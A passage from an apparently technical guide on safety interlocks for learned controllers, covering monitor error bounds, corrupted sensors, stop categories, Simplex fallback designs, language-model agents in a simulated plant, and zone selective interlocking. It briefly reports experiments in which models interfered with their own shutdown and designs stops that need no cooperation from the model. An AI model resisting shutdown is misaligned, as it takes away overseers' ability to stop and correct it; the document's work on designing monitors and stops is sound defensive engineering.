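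Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping early could only save time. These figures are therefore not evidence against a safety interlock. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping prevented it, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the progress monitor would become worthwhile. If the harm is an injury, a designer can justify many more spurious trips, at least until people start disabling the interlock.

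The study also shows how easily a test can overstate a monitor's accuracy. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the progress monitor scored 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 on the early part of each run. A designer should use the early score, because the interlock has to act before the outcome is obvious.

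### When the readings fit both safety and danger

Some errors come from missing information, and no choice of threshold removes them. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a lower bound on these errors. Take an action that is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let *α* be the chance that the monitor allows it when it is dangerous, and *β* the chance that the monitor blocks it when it is safe. Let *δ* measure how differently the sensors behave in the two situations, from 0 (identical readings) to 1 (no overlap). Then

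*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on the readings, so its chance of allowing the action can differ by at most *δ* between the two situations.

Suppose an arm is about to lower a box onto a bench where someone may have left a hand, out of the camera's view. If the image is the same whether or not the hand is there, *δ* is 0. A monitor that allows 95% of the safe movements must then allow at least 95% of the dangerous ones, however good its image recognition is.

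Adding a crude heat sensor that reads "warm" 60% of the time when a hand is there and 20% of the time when it isn't gives *δ* = 0.4, so the two error rates must add up to at least 60%. Blocking the arm on every warm reading achieves this minimum, since it blocks 20% of the safe movements and allows 40% of the dangerous ones. No algorithm can get a lower total from the same single reading. A light curtain (a row of beams across the opening) that is right 99% of the time in both situations would bring the total down to 2%.

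Taking more readings helps only if they differ between the two situations. A thousand identical camera images are no more useful than one.

Safe operation is still possible under the bound. A fence can keep hands off the bench, or the arm can move slowly and gently enough to be harmless even if a hand is there. If neither is possible, the fallback controller can take over.

### Corrupted readings and trusted sensors

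The bound above concerns sensors that are accurate but uninformative. Sensors can also be wrong because of a fault or tampering. If a tank has two thermometers, one reading 50 °C and the other 90 °C, no algorithm can tell which is wrong. If at most one thermometer may be wrong, adding a third lets the interlock rely on the majority. If two may be wrong, the tank needs five, because four could split two against two.

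Al-Eryani proves a general version of this rule for monitors in runtime assurance. If up to *q* measurement channels may be corrupted, the process must be 2*q*-sparse observable, meaning that the full state can still be worked out from the remaining readings over time after any 2*q* channels are removed. The number is 2*q* because an attacker who controls *q* channels can make the readings consistent with *q* other channels being corrupted instead. The channels need not measure the same thing, since a model of the process can link, for example, a temperature to a flow rate.

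If the condition fails, a safe history and a dangerous one can produce exactly the same readings. Even a monitor with a perfect model and unlimited computing power cannot distinguish them. To be safe, it can trip whenever the readings fit a dangerous state, as the better of his two simulated monitors did in the earlier comparison, but this lets an attacker trigger spurious trips at will. Encryption and authentication don't solve the problem, because they show where a reading came from but don't show whether it is true.

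Trusted sensors help much more than a better detector can. Al-Eryani's example is a ring of six mobile network cells. Most of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker can influence, and a few come from counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one or two corrupted channels, depending on where the counters were. With three, it could tolerate corruption of all six phone-based channels at once, because three counters are enough to work out the whole state without the phones.

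For the robot arms, the equivalent is a few position sensors with their own wiring that the learned controller and its software cannot alter. These sensors should also not share a power supply or software with the main sensors, because several monitors could then fail together. A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises has no trusted channel, and Al-Eryani shows that such a monitor cannot tolerate any corruption.

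The trusted sensors only need to measure the distance to the boundary the interlock guards, not the position of every object on the bench. With the same sensors in the six-cell network, a safety limit on the total load allowed three corrupted channels, while a separate limit on each cell allowed only one.

The placement of trusted counters can matter as much as their number, and the best placement is hard to guess. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two corrupted channels, but two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated only one. Al-Eryani warns that this result could reverse in a different network.

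The proof that the condition is sufficient assumes noise-free readings, so a real monitor needs some margin. A model error of a fraction of a per cent could also change the calculated number of tolerable channels threefold. A designer should therefore check how clearly the remaining sensors determine the state, rather than rely on the count alone.

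## Choosing what happens after a trip

A trip can do anything from adjusting one command to cutting the power. Milder responses keep more of the process running but depend on more of the system still working. Adjusting a command requires good sensors, an accurate model of the process and a learned controller that is still mostly right, whereas cutting the power requires only a switch that opens, as long as the process can tolerate losing power.

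### From a corrected command to a power cut

For one of the arms at the hypothetical site, the options run from mildest to most severe as follows.

| Response | Effect on the arm | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the action | Changes the command just enough to keep the arm inside its boundary | Sensors, process model, correcting software, motors, and most of the learned controller |
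| Limit speed or authority | Caps the tip at 0.25 m/s, or blocks the gripper | Limiter, speed sensor and motors |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Draws the arm back and puts the load down | Fallback controller, its sensors and the motors |
| Controlled stop | Slows the arm to a standstill along its path | Motors and basic motion control |
| Remove power | Clamps the joints with mechanical brakes | Power switch and brakes |

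A filter that corrects commands usually searches on every cycle for the smallest change that keeps the process safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* explains that for some machines it is hard to guarantee this search will finish in time, and that conflicting limits can leave it without a solution. The paper also describes how small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators. A correcting filter therefore needs a harsher response as a backup.

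Some designs mix the two controllers' commands instead, giving the fallback more weight as the system nears the boundary. The mixture can be worse than either command alone. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

When one response backs up another, the harsher one needs enough room to work after the milder one has failed. With the 100 ms delay and the brakes from the earlier example, an arm capped at 0.25 m/s needs 3 cm to stop. If the cap has failed and the arm is moving at its top speed of 2 m/s, it needs 60 cm. A stop with its trip point set at 3 cm therefore depends on the cap working. Calculating the trip point from the measured speed removes that dependence if the stop has its own speed sensor.

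### Stop categories, and when cutting the power is dangerous

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 slows the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

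Category 0 has the fewest parts that can fail, but it doesn't control how the machine stops, and the jolt may throw whatever an arm is carrying. Category 1 avoids the jolt but fails if the motor drive is faulty, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power whether or not the arm has stopped. Slowing from 2 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 0.4 seconds, so the timer on this arm might run for half a second. The time budget has to assume that a faulty drive keeps the arm moving for that full half second. Category 2 suits an arm whose gripper needs power to hold a heavy part, but the motors can still move the arm, so a separate monitor has to check that it stays still.

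Some machines on the ground, like aircraft in flight, are dangerous without power. A walking robot falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone, so it has to crouch or sit before the power goes off. A chemical process may need cooling long after its heaters are off.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant whose interlocks turn some equipment off and other equipment up. If the distillation column's pressure gets too high, an interlock stops the feed and steam and opens the cooling water fully. When the reactor pressure reaches 4.00 bar, another interlock turns off the heating and opens the vents, but leaves the feed running because the incoming liquid absorbs heat. A further interlock restricts the feed and stops the plant only when the reactor pressure reaches 4.35 bar.

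In a real plant, a spring can push each valve to a chosen position when the power fails, such as closed for steam and open for cooling water. An electric pump stops when the power fails, so cooling that depends on one needs back-up power.

### The Simplex switching rule

When an immediate stop is unsafe, a fallback controller must take over. The Simplex rule is to switch to it if the proposed command could take the process out of the recoverable set within the next time step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to check this. The monitor can simulate one step, calculate every state the process could reach in one step, or use a recoverable set that engineers have shrunk by the furthest the process can move in one step.

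The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but a weak one has to take over earlier. Phan and colleagues simulated an automatic insulin pump whose fallback stops the insulin. Stopping it cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the controller gives a dose that would later push the patient's blood sugar too low.

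In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stays off after a trip until someone re-enables it. Engineers also have to prove the fallback safe in advance, and certification standards keep unverified learned outputs out of the safety layer. Three later versions each relax one of these restrictions.

### Neural Simplex: returning control after retraining

Neural Simplex, the 2019 design by Phan and colleagues, retrains the learned controller while the fallback controls the machine, then returns control automatically. During retraining, the learned controller keeps producing commands, but they have no effect on the machine. The software simulates what each command would have done and penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

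The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated drives of a small rover among obstacles. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback on 1,000 drives. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of them before the retraining and in 8 afterwards. The network had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the result is weak evidence about whether a short retraining could repair a large robot policy without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

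Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one without penalizing the network, all 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable command, compared with none when they used penalties. A controller may therefore learn nothing about where the limit is if an interlock corrects its commands during training without a penalty.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied the same retraining to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. It also derived a quick switching test from a barrier certificate. The fallback took over only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so the test interfered little with normal operation.

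### Black-box Simplex: checking the fallback's plan each time

Black-box Simplex removes the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, have the monitor check each of its plans instead. On every cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of commands that should bring the process to a lasting safe state.
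3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the last safe sequence.

The process therefore always has a safe plan to follow if it started with one and the model is accurate. A car's plan might end at the side of the road. A plan for a group of aircraft can end with each flying in its own circle, which gives people time to intervene.

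In one simulation, three F-16s with a neural-network collision-avoidance system came within 175 feet of each other. With black-box Simplex, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, which leaves almost no room for errors in the flight model.

Computing time is another constraint. The software simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. Simulating a one-minute plan for all fifteen, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose new commands every 2 seconds.

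### Synergistic Simplex: using some of the learned outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) modifies a car monitor that finds obstacles with laser ranging and a simple geometric method. The method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, but it cannot determine which lane the obstacle is in, so the car also brakes for harmless ones. In the new design, the monitor gets lane positions from the learned driving model. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest.

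The monitor may use a learned function only if that function is independent of the one it guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. For example, a monitor that guards obstacle detection may use lane detection. It may not use an earlier step such as image preprocessing, because a fault there could cause errors in both the obstacle detector and the monitor. Functions that use the detector's output would create a loop, so Bansal and colleagues exclude them for now.

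In ten simulated drives past an undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car finished seven when the monitor used lane information and one when it didn't. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both versions of the monitor prevented a collision in all ten drives.

The independence condition does not rule out common-cause failures. Two functions can share inputs even if neither feeds into the other, and in the tested car a single end-to-end model produced both the obstacle and lane outputs. One failure could make the model miss an obstacle and misplace the lane markings. The monitor would still detect the obstacle but might assign it to the wrong lane, in which case the car would coast instead of braking. Bansal and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover this double fault, but argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their tests assumed correct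 lanes and stationary obstacles.

The monitor can also send the location of a missed obstacle to the learned planner and request a new route before overriding anything. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 drives this way. The method worked only when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

### Switching back without switching to and fro

If the trip and the return use the same threshold, the two controllers can keep alternating. The fallback brings the process just inside the boundary, and the learned controller pushes it out again. This wears the actuators, and rapid switching can destabilise a process that either controller alone would keep stable. One remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay in control after a switch. It should apply only to the fallback, because applying it to the learned controller would delay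 the next trip.

Another remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. The rover in the Neural Simplex tests has a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five time steps at full speed, so another trip cannot follow immediately.

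Hysteresis delays the return until the process has moved away from the limit, but the fault may still be present. Automatic return is reasonable if a gust of wind caused the trip. If a camera has broken, the same trip is likely to recur, so a latch is safer. A designer can combine the two, for example by allowing automatic return twice and latching on the third trip within ten minutes.

The interlocks in OperAItor use both hysteresis and a latch. The reactor temperature interlock trips at 348 K and resets only on explicit request, when the temperature is below 345 K. A real site also needs a rule on who may request a reset.

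### A harmful manoeuvre after a stop

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator in November 2023, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

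Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car standing in traffic is itself a hazard. The mistake was starting a new manoeuvre based on a wrong account of what had just happened. Before moving again after a stop, a car needs separate evidence that the way is clear, preferably from sensors that did not contribute to the original fault. If the readings would look the same with a person under the car, it should stay still and call for help. Staying still has drawbacks too, especially if many cars stop at once.

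### Language-model agents above fixed interlocks

Stopping the plant is often the right response to a fault, but it is expensive, and an operator who acts early can sometimes avoid it. Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether language-model agents could do the same. They used a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. It has 8 ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant.

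The agents can change a target within set limits, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or request an operation such as emergency cooling. They cannot change an interlock's threshold or override its commands. The interlocks use the true state of the simulated plant, so they are unaffected by faulty sensors that mislead the agents. A real interlock would need its own sensors, which could also fail.

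When the monitoring software detects a fault, a diagnosis step ranks the likely causes. The system then looks up relevant actions in a map of the plant's equipment, and a language model proposes up to three commands. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking these proposals:

- no check beyond whether the plant could accept the command
- a second call to the same language model, acting as a judge
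- a simulation of the next 30 minutes
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure
- the fixed rules plus a simulation

The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, 18 ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with agents.

| Model | No check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules plus simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
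| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The first three models had 5 to 8 stops with checks and 7 each without them, so most of the improvement came from having an agent, not from the checks. In the simplest cases, the agent only had to start a standby pump.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did worse with a judge than with no check. The judge was the same model as the proposer, so the two may have made the same mistakes. Fixed rules cut Llama's stops from 13 to 7, but they also required the model to record its evidence and reasoning in a structured form, which may explain the improvement.

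Checks made more difference when the agent could act repeatedly. In another set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every 5 minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times without checks, 11 times with a judge, and 5 times with either the simulation or the fixed rules. In one run without checks, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, instead of 36.

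In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, so the agents' best remaining choice was to escalate the problem.

The checking simulation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no simulation would match a real plant exactly. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

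The plant's clock also paused while the agents decided. The fastest single fault, the failure of a pump that returns liquid to the distillation column, stops the plant after 414 seconds (6.9 minutes). Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision. In a live plant, that would leave about 9 seconds to notice the fault and carry out the decision.

### Stops that do not need the controller's cooperation

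In OperAItor, the interlocks act on each command after the agents do, so the agents can make mistakes without disabling the protection. Experiments in 2026 found models interfering with their own shutdown, so a stop must act on the actuators or the model's access and not depend on the model to comply.

For a robot arm, this can be a relay that cuts power to the motors. For an agent working in a computer system, separate software on a machine the agent cannot alter can revoke its credentials, block its network connections and end its process. Ending a process halfway through a database update resembles a category 0 stop, and another program may have to reverse the partial change. Telling the model to stop can still be a useful first step, because it may comply and finish tidily, but designers should set the time budget as if the instruction will have no effect.

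The stop can also fail at the actuator. In one OperAItor fault, an interlock commands a hydrogen vent to open fully, but the vent opens only 20% of the way. The reactor therefore has a separate blowdown valve. A second route like this is useful only if the same fault cannot block both.

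## Dividing the system into zones and stopping only the faulty one

After choosing what a trip does, a designer must decide how much of the system it stops. A selective trip stops only the faulty zone and keeps the rest running. According to ABB, which makes circuit breakers, opening only the breaker nearest a fault also makes the cause easier for electricians to investigate and usually lets them restore power faster.

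The two electrical methods mentioned earlier are called time grading, which uses delays alone, and zone selective interlocking, which adds a signal between breakers.

### Time grading

In many buildings, current flows from a main breaker through feeder breakers to branch breakers, and then to the machines. A short circuit at a machine draws a large current through one breaker at each level, so all three detect it. Time grading makes each breaker wait longer than the one below it. In one typical arrangement, the branch breaker clears a fault in 0.1 seconds, the feeder breaker in 0.3 and the main breaker in 0.5. The branch breaker opens before the other two finish waiting, so the rest of the building keeps its power. If the branch breaker jams, the feeder breaker opens instead.

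The weakness is that the delay depends on the breaker's position. If a short circuit occurs just below the main breaker, no lower breaker can clear it, but the main breaker still waits half a second. Fault currents also tend to be largest there because there is less cable to limit them.

Schneider Electric's *Reducing Fault Stress with Zone-Selective Interlocking* (2014) compares the heating from faults by multiplying the square of the current by the duration. In its example, a fault of 1,000 amperes at the lowest level lasts 0.1 seconds, and one of 25,000 amperes at the highest level lasts 0.5 seconds. The second causes about 3,000 times as much heating.

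Cooper Bussmann (2005) warns that many standard equipment ratings no longer apply when a breaker has a deliberate delay, so designers have to reinforce the equipment to carry the fault current for the whole delay. A longer delay also exposes anyone nearby to more heat from an electric arc. Cooper Bussmann makes fuses, which compete with breakers, but the basic point is sound because an arc at constant current releases energy in proportion to its duration.

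### Zone selective interlocking

In this scheme, a zone is the part of the system below one breaker and above the next. The breakers follow three rules:

1. A breaker that detects a fault sends a restraint signal to the breaker directly above it.
2. A breaker that detects a fault and receives a restraint signal waits for its usual delay.
3. A breaker that detects a fault and receives no restraint signal trips at once.

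In the building above, "at once" means that the trip starts after about 0.045 seconds. Opening the contacts takes slightly longer.

| Location of the fault | Breakers that detect it | Time grading alone | With interlocking | Backup if that breaker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below a branch breaker | Branch, feeder and main | Branch, 0.1 s | Branch, 0.045 s | Feeder at 0.3 s, then main at 0.5 s |
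| Between a feeder and its branches | Feeder and main | Feeder, 0.3 s | Feeder, 0.045 s | Main at 0.5 s |
| Between the main and its feeders | Main only | Main, 0.5 s | Main, 0.045 s | Only a breaker further upstream |

For the fault in the middle row, the branch breakers carry no fault current, so they send no signal. The feeder breaker detects the fault, restrains the main breaker and trips at once. If the feeder breaker jams, the main breaker opens at 0.5 seconds, as it would under time grading. Interlocking therefore speeds up the first response but not the backup.

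The gain is greatest near the source. In Schneider Electric's example, interlocking cuts the duration of the 25,000-ampere fault from 0.5 to 0.07 seconds and the heating by 86%, while the fault at the lowest level takes 0.1 seconds with or without interlocking. Eaton's *Zone selective interlocking* (2018) gives a case in which the clearing time falls from 300 to 75 ms, and the heat reaching a person nearby falls from 13.8 to 2.1 calories per square centimetre. Cutting the time to a quarter would cut the heat only to about 3.5, so the shorter duration doesn't explain the whole reduction, and the benefit may be somewhat overstated.

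Even an unrestrained trip involves some delay. The typical Eaton logic runs its checks in a loop and trips only after two passes without a restraint signal, so that brief interference doesn't cause a false trip. It may also need to sample a full cycle of the current, which takes about 17 ms at 60 Hz.

Some breakers trip instantly, without their usual delay, when the current is extremely high. In an example from Cooper Bussmann, a 2,000-ampere breaker feeds a 100-ampere one, and any fault over 21,000 amperes opens both, cutting power to everything the larger breaker supplies. Whether interlocking can prevent this depends on the product. Eaton's paper states that interlocking does not apply to instantaneous trips, but GE's *Application and Technical Guide* describes a version that does apply to them.

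The three rules also depend on power coming from one direction. ABB's *Directional protection and directional zone selectivity* describes a food factory with two transformers feeding the same distribution bars. If a fault occurs next to one transformer, that transformer's breaker carries 13 to 15 kiloamperes and the other carries about 13, so no current threshold can reliably distinguish them. The breakers therefore also measure the direction of the current. Each waits 200 ms if the current is flowing back towards its own transformer and 300 ms if it is flowing away. A breaker that can't determine the direction uses the shorter delay.

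### When the restraint signal fails

*Devices, Systems and Methods to Monitor and Report Wiring Status* (Gao, Hosko and colleagues, 2021), a patent owned by Eaton, describes how a broken signal cable can cause a wider trip. The lower breaker clears the fault, but the breaker above it receives no restraint signal and may trip as well. Conventional systems don't monitor these cables in daily operation, so the break can stay hidden until a fault occurs.

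A breaker that was never part of the scheme causes the same problem. Schneider Electric gives an example with four feeder breakers, only three of which can restrain the main breaker. A fault below the fourth trips the main breaker at once and cuts power to all four.

Other designs return to time grading. ABB's directional breakers need auxiliary power for their signals, and without it they use their ordinary delays. According to Eaton's *No unnecessary downtime with Zone Selectivity Interlocking ZSI*, ordinary time-delayed selectivity also remains available if the signal wire is damaged. The paper gives no mechanism for this, and the patent describes the opposite behaviour, so a buyer would need to disconnect the wire on the actual product to see what it does.

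A late signal can be as bad as a lost one. Some power lines use a similar scheme, in which a relay at one end blocks the relay at the other from tripping for faults outside the line. Achey and Farrar (2020) explain that older electromechanical relays often start the blocking signal within a quarter of a cycle, or about 4 ms at 60 Hz. Replacing the relay at only one end with a digital one can disrupt this timing.

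Communication failures are common enough to plan for. *Initiatives to Address and Reduce Misoperations* (2018), from NERC, the North American grid reliability body, reports that communication equipment or signal paths caused 22% of one company's incorrect protection operations over 15 quarters, almost as many as relay failures (24.5%). These figures cover all of the company's reported cases, so they don't give a failure rate for restraint signals.

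The signal can also get stuck on, for example if a short circuit keeps the wire at a constant voltage. The upper breaker then always waits for its full delay. Engineers sometimes do this on purpose by connecting a breaker's output to its own input, usually because the devices below it can't send signals. When it happens by accident, it is hard to notice because nothing trips unnecessarily. People can see the problem only when a fault in the upper zone lasts 0.5 seconds instead of 0.045.

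A heartbeat, a regular pulse that shows the link is working, can help find bad wiring early. In the design by Gao, Hosko and colleagues, each upper breaker sends pulses down the existing signal wires during normal operation, for example every 4 ms. A lower breaker that stops receiving them reports a cable fault. Because the voltage on a healthy wire now changes regularly, the same check should also reveal a wire stuck at one voltage. The topmost breaker never receives a heartbeat, so someone has to record its position, or its normal state will look like a broken cable.

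### Choosing what a lost signal should do

The better default depends on how much harm a wide stop does and whether the time budget allows the longer delay. For robot arms near people, losing the signal should usually cause the wider trip, because losing some production by stopping four arms instead of one matters less than the injury that waiting could cause.

A wide stop is itself dangerous for a hospital's power supply or a reactor's cooling. Returning to time grading is better in those cases, but only if the equipment can withstand a fault for the full delay.

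A wide stop can also be dangerous on a ship. *Analysis and Modeling of the Hybrid Vessel's Electrical Power System* (Mosselaar, Malbašić and colleagues, 2024) models a cable-laying ship whose breakers send lock signals, which work like restraint signals. The ship's generators can withstand a severe fault for 542 to 574 ms before they lose stability. In the simulation, every breaker that detected a fault opened after 216 ms, which leaves at least 326 ms to spare. The designers left out instantaneous trips because the breakers need time to exchange lock signals and prevent a blackout. However, the software couldn't simulate the lock signals, so the study shows that there is enough time for selectivity but not that it works.

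A heartbeat can reveal the broken link before a fault occurs. The site can then slow its arms, or finish the current task and stop, instead of relying on either default.

### Bad settings stay bad

Interlocking doesn't correct badly chosen thresholds or delays. Schneider Electric requires both to increase from the lowest breaker to the highest, and recommends a study to check this before anyone connects the signal wires.

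Suppose a feeder breaker responds only above 2,000 amperes but the main breaker responds above 1,200. A fault of 1,500 amperes below the feeder then trips only the main breaker and blacks out the building. Time grading would delay that trip by half a second, but with interlocking the main breaker trips at once because it receives no restraint signal. The equivalent mistake at the robot site would be a cell monitor that is more sensitive than the monitors on the cell's arms.

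A restraint signal only makes a breaker wait for its preset delay. Schneider Electric's *Zone-selective Interlocking* warns that setting this delay to zero removes selectivity for that breaker.

### The same scheme on twelve robot arms

Suppose the interlocks at all three levels of the hypothetical site monitor each arm's position and take 20 ms to detect a fault. An unrestrained interlock commands a stop 10 ms after detection, a restrained cell interlock after 100 ms, and a restrained site interlock after 200 ms. The restraint signal takes 5 ms to arrive.

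If one arm heads for its boundary, its own interlock stops it and restrains the cell interlock. The cell interlock has also detected the fault, so it restrains the site interlock without waiting for the arm's signal. If a person walks through the light curtain around a cell, no arm interlock detects it, so the cell interlock stops its four arms 10 ms after detection. If a person enters the aisle between the cells, only the site's sensors detect it, and all twelve arms stop just as quickly. With time grading alone, the site interlock would always wait 200 ms.

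Stopping an arm takes longer when a backup interlock has to do it. If the arm's own interlock detects a fault and sends its restraint signal but its relay sticks, the cell interlock must stop the arm, and if that fails too, the site interlock must. The margins below use the stopping-distance method from earlier, with the arm starting at 1 m/s and the brakes taking 70 ms to grip.

| Interlock that stops the arm | Total delay | Distance during the delay | Speed when the brakes grip | Braking distance | Trip must come before the boundary by |
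|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 20 + 10 + 70 = 100 ms | 0.12 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.32 m |
| Cell, after restraint | 20 + 100 + 70 = 190 ms | 0.26 m | 1.76 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.57 m |
| Site, after restraint | 20 + 200 + 70 = 290 ms | 0.46 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.86 m |

If all three levels use the same trip line, the line has to be 0.57 m from the boundary for the cell to provide backup, or 0.86 m for the site to do so. The 0.86 m distance is more than half of the arm's 1.5 m reach. A separate speed limit that held the tip to 0.25 m/s would reduce the distance the site interlock needs to 8 cm.

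The restrained delays can't be much shorter without risking unnecessary stops. An arm's brakes grip 80 ms after detection, so a cell interlock that waits 100 ms has only 20 ms to check whether the arm is slowing down. ABB likewise requires a gap of more than 70 ms between its restrained and unrestrained settings, so that the upper breaker doesn't trip while the lower one is still clearing the fault.

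An interlock that has lost power is less of a problem than one with a stuck relay because it sends no restraint signal. The cell interlock therefore trips after the normal 10 ms, and the arm still needs a margin of only 0.32 m. The larger margins are for an interlock that sends the signal but fails to stop the arm.

A designer can reduce the cell's margin by ending the restraint signal unless the relay confirms that it has opened. If no confirmation arrives and the cell interlock commands a stop 30 ms after detection, the total delay is 120 ms and the margin falls from 0.57 to 0.37 m. Eaton describes a related rule for a building with two power sources. The breaker connecting the two halves opens first and stops sending its restraint signal. If the main breaker still detects a fault, it trips immediately instead of waiting for the rest of its delay.

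Confirmation from the relay doesn't prove that the brakes have gripped. If the brakes are broken, a cell interlock that uses them won't stop the arm either, so a backup for brake failure needs a separate way to stop the arm.

The cell interlock waits 10 ms before an unrestrained trip, and the signal takes 5 ms, so the arm interlock must detect the fault no more than 5 ms after the cell interlock does. If both check every 10 ms but at unrelated times, the arm interlock will miss this limit in about one case in eight, and the whole cell will stop for a fault in one arm. Synchronising the checks solves this. Waiting 16 ms instead of 10 also solves it, but adds about 1.5 cm to the distance the arm needs after an unrestrained cell stop.

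A restraint signal should only delay a trip. If it could cancel one, a stuck signal would disable the backup. The learned controller should also be unable to send the signal, because it could then hold back the interlock meant to stop it.

### Drawing zones for learned controllers

An electrical zone is a section that a breaker can disconnect. Similarly, part of a system run by a learned controller is a zone only if some mechanism can stop it while the rest keeps running. Designers can draw zones around actuators, tools and credentials, or running copies of the model.

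For robots, it is natural to divide the zones by actuator. Each arm has its own motors, so a relay can stop one arm whatever the software is doing. But parts that can't safely stop separately belong in the same zone. If two arms are carrying a glass panel, stopping only one may break the panel. The arms can be separate zones most of the time and a single zone while they carry something together.

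For a software agent, the equivalent of an actuator is a tool or the credential that gives access to it. Suppose an agent handles invoices and has separate credentials for reading the accounts and making payments. After a suspicious payment, an interlock can revoke the payment credential and let the agent keep answering questions about the accounts. If twenty agents share that credential, revoking it stops payments by all of them. The time budget has to include the delay until the payment server starts refusing requests, because some systems accept a revoked login token until it expires.

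The third option is to stop one instance of the model, meaning one running copy with its own inputs and memory. This helps when something misleading in that copy's memory caused the fault. But at some sites, a single process computes the commands for every arm. Ending that process would stop all twelve arms, so the zone is the whole site unless the interlock can block the commands to one arm.

These options can overlap, because one model instance may control two arms and one agent may use five tools. A designer can check the plan by listing everything that stops when each switch opens. If the list includes something outside the intended zone, the plan is wrong or the system needs another switch.

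When controllers pass work to one another, a single fault may trigger alarms in several zones. For example, if one agent extracts figures from invoices and another uses them to schedule payments, an incorrect figure could trigger alarms on both. A monitor can help locate the fault by checking each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, much as ABB's breakers measure the direction of the current. If the second agent received a wrong figure, the fault arose earlier, but if its input was correct and its output was wrong, the fault is probably in that agent.

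Schneider Electric recommends interlocking as many levels as possible because many faults occur low in the system. With more levels, the system can stop smaller zones, but the last backup acts later. If the robot site added a fourth level with another 100 ms delay, its highest interlock would need 1.06 m instead of 0.86 m.

### Conditions for using restraint signals

Stopping only the faulty zone works only if a fault shows up where it arises. In a building with one power source, the fault current flows through every breaker between the source and the fault, so the last breaker it passes through identifies the faulty zone. A jammed joint on a robot arm also shows up where it arises. But a flaw in a policy that all twelve arms share may show up first in whichever arm meets a situation that triggers it, even though every arm has the flaw.

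The lower interlock should also limit its restraint signal to kinds of fault that it can clear. Opening an arm's relay stops its motors, but revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a job that the agent has already started on another machine. If the lower interlock sends the signal anyway, it only delays the level that could stop the job.

Finally, the signal has to arrive in time. A 5 ms signal is fast enough for the arms, but some software links are much slower. In the mobile network test described earlier, delivering a decision took up to 339 ms. With a link that slow, a cell interlock would have to wait at least 339 ms before it could conclude that no signal was coming and trip, and the arm would need about 1.1 m to stop. If the interlock tripped the whole cell without waiting, the arm would need only 0.32 m, so the wider stop would be the better design.

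## Handling failures that have no single location

An error in a learned controller does not mark its path the way a short circuit does by tripping breakers. For example, a wrong position estimate passes from one program to the next exactly as a correct one would.

### Why the nearest interlock can be the wrong one

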